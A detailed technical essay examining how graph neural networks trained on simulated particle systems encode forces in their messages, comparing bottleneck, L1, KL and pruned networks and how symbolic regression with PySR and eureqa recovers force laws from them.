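Predicting *e*₁ from *f* gives an R² of about 0.01, because the force accounts for only 4 of *e*₁'s total sum of squares of 404. For *e*₂, R² is 0. These values are typical of the standard networks in the 2020 table, yet the difference *e*₁ − *e*₂ gives the force exactly, so predicting *f* from *e*₁ and *e*₂ together gives an R² of 1.

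Selecting components by variance could also miss the force. The researchers fitted only the two or three components out of 100 that varied most, but a component can vary a lot without affecting the prediction, because the node function might not use it. The node function could instead take a remaining component equal to 0.01*f* and multiply it by 100. The standard network has no penalty on message size, so nothing in its training pushes the force into the components that vary most.

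A low R² can also occur when a message depends on the force non-linearly. For example, if forces to the left and right are equally common and a component equals *f*², a linear fit detects no relationship. The standard network's low prediction errors show that information about the forces does reach the node function, because accurate predictions require the summed message and the receiver's own state to determine the net force almost completely. The 2020 table shows only that the components that vary most are not linear mixtures of force components.

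The direction of the fit matters much less for bottleneck networks, because they have no unselected components and a network that predicts well cannot have lost part of the force. The fits could still disagree if the two components were nearly parallel. If *e*₁ = *f_x* + *f_y* and *e*₂ = *f_x* + 0.9*f_y*, then *f_y* = 10(*e*₁ − *e*₂), and errors of 0.01 in the messages can become an error of 0.2 in the force. The 1/*r* force has an R² of 1.000, so there is little error to magnify.

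The two papers by Cranmer and colleagues and the one by Tan and colleagues do not report a reverse fit, and a published one is hard to find. Running one on a trained standard network would take little compute, but a high R² would need careful interpretation, because each of the 100 components is a different function of the two bodies' states, and a weighted sum of 100 varied functions can approximate many quantities, including some that the network never uses. The same fit on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from this flexibility. Codes can also score well. For the message (*x*, *x*²) and a force of *x*³, the reverse fit has an R² of 0.84, the same as the fit of the first component to the force.

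The node function allows a more direct check, because it contains the translation from messages to accelerations that the network uses. One could change the summed message slightly and measure how the prediction changes. For the message (*f* + *u*, *u*), the prediction always rises by one unit for each unit added to the first component and falls by one unit for each unit added to the second. Applying these weights, 1 and −1, to a single message gives the force. For the cubic code, the response changes with the sums, so there is no fixed translation.

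### Is a linear match enough?

Han, Kammer and Fink (2022), in *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, raise a different objection, which applies to the bottleneck networks themselves. They call the linear correlation between messages and forces a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for saying that a network has inferred the interactions. They tested the 2020 design with the message length equal to the number of dimensions, and found that the two messages between a pair of bodies are not equal and opposite, although Newton's third law requires this of forces.

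The network may still have the right force law despite such a violation. If each message is a fixed linear transformation of the force plus a constant **c**, the two opposite forces cancel and the messages add up to 2**c** instead of zero. The message function may also divide by the receiver's mass. Two bodies with masses 1 and 4 that pull on each other with a force of 8 would then have messages of 8 and −2. In both cases symbolic regression could still find the right dependence on distance. But the correct sizes and directions of the forces can't be read straight from the messages, and finding the right transformation by regression requires the true forces.

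Han and colleagues removed this freedom by replacing the node function with a fixed calculation based on Newton's second law, leaving the message function as the only neural network. The sum of the messages, divided by the receiver's mass, must now equal the acceleration. If the predictions are perfect, changing one sender's state must change its message and its force by the same amount. Any difference between message and force must therefore be the same for every sender, and it must be zero because otherwise the total would be wrong.

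Han and colleagues trained their networks on eight bodies and tested them on twelve as well. They report that their design predicts more accurately than the 2020 design, generalises better to larger systems and is more robust to noise. Their design can be used only when the researcher already knows how the forces on a body determine the quantity the network predicts.

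## How is an equation read off a message?

Symbolic regression can recover a force law from messages without using the true forces. Cranmer and colleagues applied it to the trained message function, but they chose the variables and operators beforehand, which limited the laws the search could find.

### Preparing the data

The researchers first pick a message component to fit. In 2020 they chose the one that varied most over the data, and each force formula they published describes a single component. A reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues asked why they had not used the others. One component is enough to show how a force depends on distance and mass, because every linear mixture of force components has the same dependence. But it doesn't show whether the whole message covers every direction. Tan and colleagues later fitted two message components from each network, with a separate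 search for each component.

In a 2020 search, Cranmer and colleagues used 5,000 examples. Each listed the masses, charges and positions of the receiver (body 1) and the sender (body 2), along with the value of the message component. They then replaced the positions with the differences Δ*x* = *x*₂ − *x*₁ and Δ*y* = *y*₂ − *y*₁ and the distance *r*.

This replacement saves the search a lot of work. For a 1/*r*² force in the plane, the expected formula is

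$$e_1 = \frac{a\,m_2\Delta x + b\,m_2\Delta y}{r^3},$$

where *a* and *b* are constants. The cube appears because Δ*x*/*r* and Δ*y*/*r* give the direction of the force and 1/*r*² its strength. The formula has a complexity of 17 if every operator, variable and constant counts as one and *r*³ is a product of three *r*'s. From raw positions, the search would have to construct the differences and the distance itself. The same formula would then have a complexity of 35, with each power counting three times as much as a plus sign.

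Cranmer and colleagues describe the search as working "without using prior knowledge for each force's form", which is true of the exponent, since the search has to find it. But Δ*x*, Δ*y* and *r* are especially suitable for forces that act along the line between two bodies and depend on their distance. The search inputs don't include velocities, so it could not find a velocity-dependent force such as the damping in the damped springs. The paper gives no formula for that system.

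Tan and colleagues also added 0.01 to *r* before the search, because the simulator adds the same constant to every distance. Someone studying real bodies would have no such constant to copy.

Whoever runs the search also chooses its operators. In 2020 the researchers allowed the four arithmetic operations, powers, exponentials, logarithms, the comparisons > and <, and a conditional, IF(condition, *a*, *b*), which equals *a* when the condition holds and *b* otherwise. Tan and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials and logarithms. With no roots or fractional powers, their search depended on having *r* as an input, because *r*³ cannot be written exactly as a product or sum of Δ*x* and Δ*y*. It also could not exactly express a force that switches off at a certain distance.

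### The evolutionary search

Cranmer and colleagues ran their first searches with eureqa, a commercial program based on work that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published in 2009. Eureqa is closed-source, and according to Cranmer it is no longer commonly used. The later experiments use PySR, Cranmer's open-source program, instead. Both programs search for formulas by a process modelled on natural selection.

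PySR starts with several separate populations of formulas. In each population it repeatedly holds a tournament, in which it draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and compares their fitness, which combines accuracy and simplicity. The fitter formula usually wins, but PySR sometimes picks a weaker one, so a formula that isn't yet accurate can survive long enough to improve.

The program copies the winner and changes the copy. A mutation alters, adds or removes a node of the expression tree. A crossover swaps branches between two formulas. For example, adding a factor of *m*₂ to −34.8Δ*x*/*r*² and adjusting the constant gives −15.6*m*₂Δ*x*/*r*². Both formulas appear in the published list for the 1/*r* force, and the added factor reduces the mean absolute error from 31 to 8. The program may reject a change, with a probability that depends on the new formula's fitness.

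After a set number of tournaments, PySR simplifies formulas, for instance by turning *x* + *x* + *x* into 3*x*, and tunes their constants. Tuning matters because a formula with the right form but the wrong constants can fit worse than one with the wrong form. Formulas also occasionally migrate between populations. Throughout the search, PySR keeps the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

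Tan and colleagues ran each search for 7,000 iterations and limited formulas to a complexity of 25. Symbolic regression on a message function took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max, a laptop and desktop chip.

### Choosing a formula from the list

The search returns a list of formulas, and the selection score picks one. It compares each formula with the next simpler one on the list:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log E_j - \log E_{j-1}}{c_j - c_{j-1}}.$$

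*E_j* is the mean absolute error of formula *j*, and *c_j* is its complexity. A high score means the error falls by a large factor for each unit of added complexity. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the highest score.

They published the full lists for two bottleneck networks in the plane. The table below shows the main part of the list for the 1/*r* force, with scores calculated from the published errors.

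| Complexity | Formula for *e*₁, 1/*r* force | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8.71Δ*x*/*r* | 68.3 | 0.23 |
| 8 | −34.8Δ*x*/*r*² | 31.2 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6*m*₂Δ*x*/*r*² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δ*y* − 15.6*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

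From complexity 14 to 16, the error falls by a factor of 5.3. The natural logarithm of 5.3 is 1.67, and dividing by the two added units of complexity gives a score of 0.84. This is the highest score on the list, and the formula at complexity 16 has the form of the true law.

The 1/*r*² force is a closer contest.

| Complexity | Formula for *e*₁, 1/*r*² force | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δ*y*/*r*² | 914 | 0.25 |
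| 12 | −142*m*₂Δ*y*/*r*³ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152*m*₂Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 131 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δ*x* − 152*m*₂Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δ*x* − 154*m*₂Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9*m*₂Δ*x* − 154*m*₂Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3*m*₂Δ*x* − 153*m*₂Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

By these numbers, the rule selects the formula at complexity 12, which contains only Δ*y*. The formula at complexity 20 contains both coordinates and has about a ninth of the error, but scores slightly lower. A formula scores high when it improves sharply on the previous one, however large its remaining error is.

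The result depends on how the network happened to orient its messages. Here the message component lies almost along the *y* axis, with a coefficient of 154 on *m*₂Δ*y* and 20 on *m*₂Δ*x*, so leaving out Δ*x* reduces accuracy only slightly. In the 1/*r* network the two coefficients are 15.5 and 4.59, so the smaller term matters more than it does here. Another network trained on the same 1/*r*² data could orient its messages along different axes, and the rule might then select the full formula.

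The simpler formula still has the right dependence on distance and on the sender's mass, so a physicist could identify the law from it, but it would be a poor replacement for the message function. One remedy would be to consider only formulas whose error is at most twice the lowest on the list. That would select the formula with complexity 20 for the 1/*r*² force and leave the choice for the 1/*r* force unchanged.

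Tan and colleagues published a list with a similar near tie, from a 1/*r*² network in which the training program gradually switched off surplus message components. The formula at complexity 16 gives Δ*x* and Δ*y* equal weight and scores 0.34. The formula at complexity 18 gives Δ*y* 0.59 times the weight of Δ*x*, has half the error, and scores 0.35. Both formulas have the right dependence on distance and mass, so the choice affects only the relative weights of Δ*x* and Δ*y*.

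### Putting the formula back

After formulas replace the message and node functions, refitting their constants to the original data can correct errors from both the network and the search. Suppose the correct constant is 1, the network has learned the equivalent of 0.97, and the search settles on 0.95. Refitting can bring the constant back to 1 if the formula has the right form, but it only adjusts constants, so it can't correct a wrong form.

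The node formula can undo any rescaling of the messages, so refitting does not give every constant a unique value. The paper reports such a refit for its dark-matter formula, but the force laws it prints are fits to single message components.

Tan and colleagues' software package, SymTorch, makes the substitution inside a working network. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs* demonstrates this on the 2020 force experiments. After the substitution, the user can keep the formulas fixed and continue training the rest of the network, so that it can compensate for errors in the formulas.

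They measured the effect on a different kind of network, trained on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Replacing the network's central part with formulas raised the mean squared error on test data from 8.2 to 15.7, and further training of the surrounding layers lowered it to 12.7. This test data came from the same trajectory as the training data. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, however, the versions with formulas had substantially lower errors than the original network. A formula that fits a network imperfectly can therefore predict better than the network if what it leaves out is specific to the training data.

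### Why search the network and not the data?

The search could in principle run directly on positions and accelerations. Cranmer and colleagues explain the difficulty with an invented example. A series of 100 measurements, each consisting of five numbers, determines a single number *z*:

$$z = y^2, \qquad y = \sum_{j=1}^{100} \big[\exp(x_{j,3}) + \cos(2x_{j,1})\big].$$

Here *x*_{j,3} is the third number in measurement *j*. The problem has two unknown functions, one applied to each measurement and one applied to the sum. If each has a billion candidates, searching for them separately on a trained network reduces 10¹⁸ combinations to 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million candidates per second, this shortens the search from about 32,000 years to 33 minutes.

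An evolutionary search doesn't try every candidate, so these times are only a guide to relative difficulty. The calculation also assumes that the network divides the problem the same way the formula does, which is not true if its messages only encode the senders' positions.

The joint search in this example at least has a sum of terms of the same form built into it. A search on raw data has to find that structure as well. For six bodies in the plane under a 1/*r*² force, the acceleration of one body along *x* is a sum of five terms. Written in raw coordinates, each term has a complexity of 25, and the whole formula has a complexity of 129.

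When Cranmer and colleagues gave eureqa this kind of problem, every formula it returned fitted very badly, even after the search had converged. The formula they printed for the acceleration of body 2 does not resemble gravity. It contains the term 0.426/(367*y*₄ − 1470), which becomes infinite when body 4's *y* coordinate is about 4, wherever body 2 is.

The failure shows that raw data are too hard for eureqa, but it doesn't show how much the network helped, because the search on messages had Δ*x*, Δ*y* and *r* as inputs and the search on raw data did not. A fairer comparison would supply the differences and distances for every pair and require the formula to be a sum of identical terms. The meta-reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues, who summarised the reviewers' verdict, asked for a baseline of symbolic regression alone and for comparisons with other programs. The published raw-data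 test uses only eureqa.

### Which formulas match the law?

The clearest success in the 2020 paper is the spring force in the plane. The network had messages of 100 numbers and an L1 penalty, a training cost on the absolute size of message components. Apart from a constant of −0.0025 and a difference of 0.01 in one coefficient, the formula that the search found simplifies to

$$e_1 = (0.60\Delta x + 1.36\Delta y)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{r}\Big).$$

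A spring with a natural length of 1 exerts a force proportional to *r* − 1 along the direction (Δ*x*/*r*, Δ*y*/*r*), which gives the same factor of 1 − 1/*r*. The formula is closer to the simulated force than the "expected" form printed beside it, which uses *r* − 1 without dividing by *r*.

For the 1/*r*² force in three dimensions, a bottleneck network gave

$$e_1 = \frac{0.021\,m_2\Delta x - 0.077\,m_2\Delta y}{r^3}.$$

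Another reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues pointed out that the formula is missing Δ*z*. The message component may lie almost in the *xy* plane, or the selection score may have favoured a formula that omits a small Δ*z* term, as it favoured one without Δ*x* in the two-dimensional case. The formula has the right dependence on distance and mass, but other message components would have to supply the *z* direction.

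The discontinuous force is harder to judge. The formula, again from a network with an L1 penalty, is equivalent to

$$e_1 = \begin{cases} r\,(0.19\Delta x + 0.15\Delta y) - 0.038 & \text{if } r > 2, \\ -0.038 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The search found the correct switching distance of 2. Beyond it, the formula gives a force that grows as *r*², which matches the paper's main text. The supplement, however, lists a potential energy of (*r* − 1)², which implies a force proportional to *r* − 1. The two forces are easy to confuse over a short range, because 0.2*r*² stays within 20 per cent of *r* − 1 between distances of 2 and 4. The *r*² force also has a simpler *x*-component, proportional to *r*Δ*x* rather than Δ*x*(1 − 1/*r*). If the simulator used the potential in the supplement, the formula gives the wrong force beyond a distance of 2.

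The paper also prints two failures. A standard network trained on the 1/*r* force in three dimensions gave

$$e_1 = \frac{0.041 + c\,m_2}{r},$$

where *c* is 0.021 when Δ*z* is positive and 0.067 otherwise. This falls off as 1/*r* and increases with the sender's mass, like the strength of the true force. But its only information about direction is whether the sender is above or below the receiver. The other failure is a three-dimensional spring network with a KL penalty, which pulls each message component towards a standard normal distribution. Its formula, 0.57Δ*y* + 0.32Δ*z*, describes a spring with no natural length. The true force vanishes at a distance of 1 and pushes the bodies apart when they are closer, while this formula only ever pulls.

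### What counts as a success

The reviewer who noticed the missing Δ*z* also asked for a table showing whether the method had found the expected formula in each experiment. The published supplement includes this table, which marks the results for eight systems and four kinds of network with ticks and crosses. Cranmer and colleagues used PySR for the table because eureqa did not let them fix the search settings and the total number of mutations for each force law. The success rates for the different penalties are mainly relevant to whether a network can find the right message length by itself.

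The table has a tick for the three-dimensional spring with a KL penalty, which the text presents as a failure. The change of program could explain the conflict, since the formulas in the text came from eureqa, but the researchers report that the two programs gave equivalent results for formulas this simple, given enough time. The table gives no formula for the tick, and R² for this network is only 0.214, so the case is weak evidence that the method recovered the spring law.

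Tan and colleagues were more specific. They marked each of two message components separately and noted when a formula contained an extra constant or only one coordinate. Even so, some of their successes are generous. One formula that they list as a successful reconstruction, for a 1/*r*² force and a network with an L1 penalty, is

$$e_1 = \frac{m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y + 0.435)}{r^3}.$$

The constant 0.435 makes little difference for distant bodies, but it dominates when bodies are 0.1 apart, because Δ*x* + Δ*y* is then at most 0.14 in size. The message then stays positive even if the sender moves to the opposite side of the receiver, which should reverse its sign. The 2020 formula at complexity 20 has a similar constant, 6.07, but for a sender of mass 1 this constant outweighs the *y* term only when Δ*y* is below about 0.04. Both formulas have the right power of *r*, but the one with 0.435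 gives the wrong direction for many close encounters, where a 1/*r*² force is strongest.

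## Can the network find the right message length by itself?

In a bottleneck network, the user has to choose the message length in advance. For forces this is easy, because the accelerations in the training data have as many components as the force. In other problems, such as predicting a property of a dark matter halo from its neighbours, nobody knows how many numbers a message should contain. Researchers have tried three methods that start with long messages and reduce them during training: an L1 penalty, a KL penalty and pruning. The L1 penalty often leaves messages that match the force, but it failed on electric charges. The KL penalty makes predictions much worse. Pruning gave good formulas for all four force laws in the 2026 experiments, but the user has to specify how many components to keep.

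### The L1 penalty

Cranmer and colleagues trained networks with messages of 100 numbers and added the size of the messages to the training cost:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + 0.01 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} |e_{k,j}| + 10^{-8}\sum_l w_l^2$$

*N* is the number of messages, *e*_{k,j} is component *j* of message *k*, and the *w_l* are the weights of the network.

Because the L1 penalty uses the absolute value, moving a component from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as moving it from 1.02 to 1.01. With a squared penalty, the first reduction would be about 68 times smaller than the second. The L1 penalty therefore keeps pushing a component toward zero just as strongly when the component is already small. If the node function doesn't use the component, shrinking it doesn't raise the prediction error, so it ends up at or near zero. The components that carry the force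 remain because losing them would raise the prediction error by more than it would lower the penalty.

A video published with the paper shows this happening for four bodies connected by springs in two dimensions. It shows the 15 message components that vary most. More and more of them fade during training, and the two largest become almost exact linear combinations of the force components.

However, the node function can undo any rescaling of the messages, so halving them all halves the penalty and leaves the predictions unchanged. Only the loss term for the weights counteracts this, and it is very weak. Suppose two active components feed the 300 units of the node function's first hidden layer through 600 weights of size 0.1. Doubling those weights to make up for the halved messages raises the sum of their squares from 6 to 24, which adds 0.00000018 to the loss. If the absolute values of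 an average message's components add up to 1, halving the messages lowers the penalty by 0.005, nearly 28,000 times as much.

Shrinking the messages doesn't hide the force, but it lets the network keep surplus components with little penalty. Ninety-eight of them, each of size 0.0001, would add only about 0.0001 to the loss, and the node function could still scale them up and use them. Training doesn't always shrink the messages much. The L1 network's spring formula, with coefficients of 0.60 and 1.36, describes messages about three quarters the size of the simulated force.

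The L1 penalty also depends on the total size of the components, not their number. Splitting one component into two equal halves leaves the penalty unchanged, and adding a component can even lower it. Suppose two components stand for the force along *x* and along *y*. A force of size 1 at 45 degrees then has a penalty of 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414. If a third component stood for that diagonal, the message function could use it alone, with a penalty of 1. The penalty thus favours messages with few active components, but different messages could use different ones. L1 training in two dimensions could plausibly produce two components that serve for every message, but the penalty doesn't guarantee this.

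### The KL penalty

The KL penalty works by making messages noisy. For each of 100 components, the message function outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance σ², so it has 200 outputs. During training, the program draws each component at random from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and the node function receives the sum of the draws. The penalty, which has a weight of 1, is

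$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{k,j}^2 + \sigma_{k,j}^2 - \ln \sigma_{k,j}^2\right).$$

Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the standard normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A component with that mean and variance is pure noise. It gives the node function no information, and its penalty is zero once the constant is subtracted. An informative component needs a mean that changes from pair to pair and noise small enough for the change to be detectable. If the mean has an average square of 1 and σ is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3.

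Unlike the L1 penalty, the KL penalty increases when components duplicate each other. Suppose two components carry the same quantity and the node function averages them. Each can then have noise of 0.14, because averaging reduces it to 0.1. Together they add 3.9 to the penalty, while a single component with noise of 0.1 adds 2.3. In theory, the KL penalty should therefore be better at concentrating the force in as few components as possible.

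### Pruning

Pruning switches components off directly. Tan and colleagues ran 10,240 examples through the message function, measured how much each component varied, and set the least variable ones to zero. They repeated this during training on a cosine schedule. In its usual form, such a schedule keeps

$$n(t) = n_{\text{end}} + \frac{n_{\text{start}} - n_{\text{end}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

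components at step *t*, where *T* is the step at which pruning ends. Here *n*_start was 100, *n*_end was 2, and pruning ended 65 per cent of the way through training. The number of components falls slowly at first, fastest when about 51 remain, and slowly again near the end. For the last 35 per cent of training, the network is in effect a bottleneck network.

Variance is an imperfect measure of a component's importance, so pruning may remove a component that carried part of the force. This does less harm during training than afterwards, because the message function can still learn to put that part into the remaining components.

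### What the penalties achieved in 2020

Cranmer and colleagues tested the L1 and KL penalties on the same data as the standard and bottleneck networks. For the linear fit, they chose message components in the L1 networks by how much they varied, as in the standard networks, and those in the KL networks by their KL divergence.

| System | R², bottleneck | R², L1 | R², KL | Error, L1 | Error, KL |
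|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 | 52 | 60 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 1/*r*, 2D | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/*r*, 3D | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| 1/*r*², 2D | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 1/*r*², 3D | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Springs, 2D | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 3.8 |

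The L1 penalty worked very well on gravity-like forces and springs, with R² between 0.977 and 1.000, but not at all on charges. The bottleneck network has a higher R² than the L1 network in four systems, the two are equal in three, and the L1 network is ahead only for springs in three dimensions, by 0.005. These results contradict the paper's claim that the L1 networks showed "the highest correlations" with the true forces, although the claim does hold against the KL networks if charges are left out.

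The paper also claims that L1 usually gives the best predictions, and this is correct. The L1 network had the lowest or joint lowest error of the four kinds of network on 9 of 12 datasets, counting the damped and discontinuous springs. The researchers speculate that this is related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network is likely to contain a small part whose starting weights happen to suit the task. A message with 100 components gives the network more chances to contain such a part than a message with two.

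A high R² for the L1 networks doesn't quite show that they found the right message length. The researchers knew the dimension of the force, so they examined two message components in 2D and three in 3D. R² doesn't measure whether the other 97 or 98 components were inactive, and the paper gives no count of active components for the force experiments. The clearest count comes from the dark-matter network, where one component had a standard deviation of about 0.01 and the other 99 were below 0.00000001. Publishing the same standard deviations for each force law would settle the question.

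Symbolic regression found the correct law for six of the eight L1 networks, all but the two trained on charges. It also found the correct law for four of the eight KL networks, those trained on the 1/*r* force and on springs in two and three dimensions. R² is only a rough guide to whether the search succeeded. The search succeeded on the KL network for the three-dimensional 1/*r* force, which had an R² of 0.332, but failed on the one for the two-dimensional 1/*r*² force, which had an R² of 0.770.

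### Why might the L1 penalty fail on charges?

The L1 networks predicted the motion of charges about as well as the other networks. In three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four, 0.94, even though the messages it used to predict accelerations had almost no linear relation to the force (R² = 0.002).

Cranmer and colleagues do not discuss the cause. A penalty too weak relative to the prediction error is unlikely to be the cause, because the L1 penalty still produced an R² of 0.977 for the 1/*r*² force in three dimensions, where the prediction error was larger, at 3.4.

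Another possibility is that the messages carried the sender's electric field. The force between two charges is proportional to *q*₁*q*₂, where *q*₁ belongs to the receiver and *q*₂ to the sender, and each charge is either +1 or −1. The message function could leave out *q*₁, and the node function could multiply the summed message by it, without making the predictions any worse. The message would then match the force for positive receivers and point the opposite way for negative ones. Both kinds are equally common, so the two relations would cancel in a fit to all receivers, and R² would be near 0.

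This is consistent with the theoretical argument for linear messages, which allows a different linear transformation for each receiver. Symbolic regression would then return a formula with *q*₂ but not *q*₁, which would count as a failure in a strict comparison with the force law. The bottleneck networks could have done the same, but their high R² shows that they didn't, so this explanation doesn't account for why the L1 networks would differ. Fitting the messages separately for positively and negatively charged receivers would test the explanation.

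### Why do KL networks predict so badly?

The KL networks had much larger errors than the others on almost every dataset. For springs in the plane, the KL network's error was 1.7, about 36 times that of the standard network.

The weight of the penalty can explain most of this. Suppose two components carry the force and the prediction error is proportional to their noise. Halving the noise raises the penalty by 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4. This reduces the sum of the error and the penalty if the error is 4, because the error falls by 2, but not if the error is 2, because it falls by only 1. The two effects balance at an error of about 2 in the plane and, with three components, about 3 in space. For the 1/*r* force and the three kinds of spring, the reported errors are 1.5 to 3.5 in the plane and 3.3 to 4.2 in space, so this simple estimate is roughly right.

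By the same estimate, a weight of 0.01 would allow errors about 100 times smaller. The paper reports results for only one weight of each penalty, 0.01 for L1 and 1 for KL, so its comparison of the two partly reflects the difference in weights. The KL penalty might do considerably better with a smaller weight.

### The 2026 repetition

Tan and colleagues trained L1, KL and pruned networks alongside their standard and bottleneck ones. The table shows how many of the two fitted message components had the correct form.

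| System | Error, L1 | Error, KL | Error, pruned | Correct forms, L1 | Correct forms, KL | Correct forms, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 18.06 | 39.80 | 19.40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 1/*r* | 0.32 | 15.40 | 0.28 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 1/*r*² | 21.67 | 57.80 | 23.77 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Springs | 0.20 | 7.29 | 0.23 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

All eight components had a correct form in the bottleneck and pruned networks, six in the L1 networks, and four in both the KL and the standard networks.

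Some of the correct forms are incomplete. For charges, the pruned network's second component gave

$$e_2 = \frac{q_1q_2(\Delta x - 0.033)}{(r + 0.036)\,r^2} + 0.086,$$

which has two small unwanted constants inside the fraction and no Δ*y*. The first component has the full form, so the network's messages needn't have lost a direction of the force. One of the pruned network's formulas for the 1/*r* force also has an extra constant. The L1 network's only correct formula for charges contains just one coordinate. For the 1/*r*² force, the table marks the L1 formula as having only one coordinate too, although the formula printed in the paper has both.

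The L1 result for charges is only slightly better than in 2020, since one of the two components still failed. For the 1/*r*² force, the L1 network did worse than the 2020 result suggested, although the earlier researchers had examined only one component. The penalty may also matter, because the 2026 paper defines it as an average over all message components, whereas in 2020 it was an average over messages. If the code follows this definition, the new penalty is 100 times weaker for messages of length 100.

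The KL networks again predicted badly. Their error for springs was 7.29, about 30 times the standard network's and close to the accelerations' standard deviation of about 7.5. For the 1/*r* force, the error was 15.40 and the standard deviation 9.4. Always predicting the average acceleration would give a mean absolute error of no more than 9.4 per component, or 18.7 if the paper adds the errors along *x* and *y*. The KL network's error for this force was therefore either larger than that of a constant guess or not far below the 18.7 limit.

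Even so, both KL components had the right form for springs and for the 1/*r*² force, with Δ*x* in one and Δ*y* in the other, so together they cover both directions in the plane. This is probably because the noise affects the node function more than the message function. When the noise in a sum is as large as the signal, and both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the signal is half the observed value. A node function trained on such sums learns to scale down its predictions. In testing, Tan and colleagues replaced the random draws with their means, which removed the noise, but the node function still scaled down its predictions. The means could therefore follow the force law while the predicted accelerations were too small.

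Jespersen (2026) writes in the review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* that the "physically intuitive workings" of graph networks make them more interpretable than other deep-learning architectures. All five kinds of network here have the same basic architecture, yet the share of readable components ranges from half to all. Jespersen defines an inductive bias as a set of assumptions that ranks one solution above another when both fit the training data equally well. Summing over pairs is one such assumption, and a short or sparse message is another. In these experiments, summing over pairs was often not enough to make the standard networks' components readable.

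### Does pruning find the number of components?

Tan and colleagues present pruning as an alternative to the bottleneck, and write that with pruning "we do not require knowledge of the dimensionality of the system beforehand". They say that pruning reduces the message length "until it matches that of the system". Without being given the dimensionality, the program could do this only if it had a rule for when to stop.

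SymTorch's documentation describes no rule for finding the right message length automatically. According to its *API Reference*, the function that sets up pruning has default values for the schedule's shape and end point, but the user must supply the initial number of components, the final number and the number of training steps. In SymTorch's notebook for the force experiments, the pruned and bottleneck networks both end with two components, the correct number for forces in a plane.

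A worked example shows what happens when the user asks for more components than necessary. In SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*, a network learns to compute a single number,

$$y = 2.5x_0^2 - 1.3\sin x_4,$$

from five inputs. The first part of the network has 32 outputs, and the second part is a linear function of them. One output equal to *y* would be enough, but the user sets the final number to two. The number of active outputs falls to 18, 11, 6, 4 and finally 2, and the program stops there. Symbolic regression gives roughly −9.2*x*₀² + (3.8 + *x*₀) sin *x*₄ for one output and 9.1*x*₀² − 5.0 sin *x*₄ for the other. Both are close to multiples of *y*, so the second output is nearly redundant. Pruning left as many components as the user requested, which was one more than the task needed.

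Pruning could be used to find the right message length by continuing past two components to one and watching the prediction error. For a force in the plane, the error should stay about the same down to two components and rise sharply at one, because a single number can't specify both the strength and the direction of a net force. But this test works equally well with bottleneck networks, since training three of them, with messages of length one, two and three, would show the same jump.

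Pruning might still have an advantage if starting with many components helps the network find a good solution, as the lottery ticket hypothesis suggests. The published errors are little evidence of this. The pruned network had a larger error than the bottleneck network for charges, the 1/*r* force and springs, and a smaller one only for the 1/*r*² force.

With an L1 penalty, the network comes closer to finding the message length by itself, because nobody specifies how many components should remain. Someone still has to choose the penalty's weight and the threshold below which a component counts as inactive. In the dark-matter network, the threshold was easy to choose because the active component was so much larger than the rest.

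### How reliable are the comparisons?

Tan and colleagues published one error for each combination of network and force law, with no spread over repeated trainings. Small differences, such as 18.06 for the L1 network and 18.20 for the standard network on charges, could therefore be due to the random starting weights.

The L1 networks gave more consistent results across the two papers than the KL networks. If the first component listed in 2026 is the one that varied most, the L1 networks gave the right form for 1/*r*, 1/*r*² and springs in both papers, and failed on charges in both. In both papers the L1 network also had a lower error than the standard and bottleneck networks for the 1/*r*² force and a higher one for the 1/*r* force. For the KL networks in the plane, the 2020 search succeeded for the 1/*r* force and failed for the 1/*r*² force, while the 2026 search failed for 1/*r* and succeeded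 for 1/*r*². The papers aren't fully independent, since Miles Cranmer is an author of both and the 2026 team generated its data with the 2020 code.

SymTorch's notebook also calculates R² twice, once with all pairs of bodies and once without the 10 per cent that fit worst. The second value is less affected by extreme close encounters, but it is bound to look better because it leaves out the largest errors.

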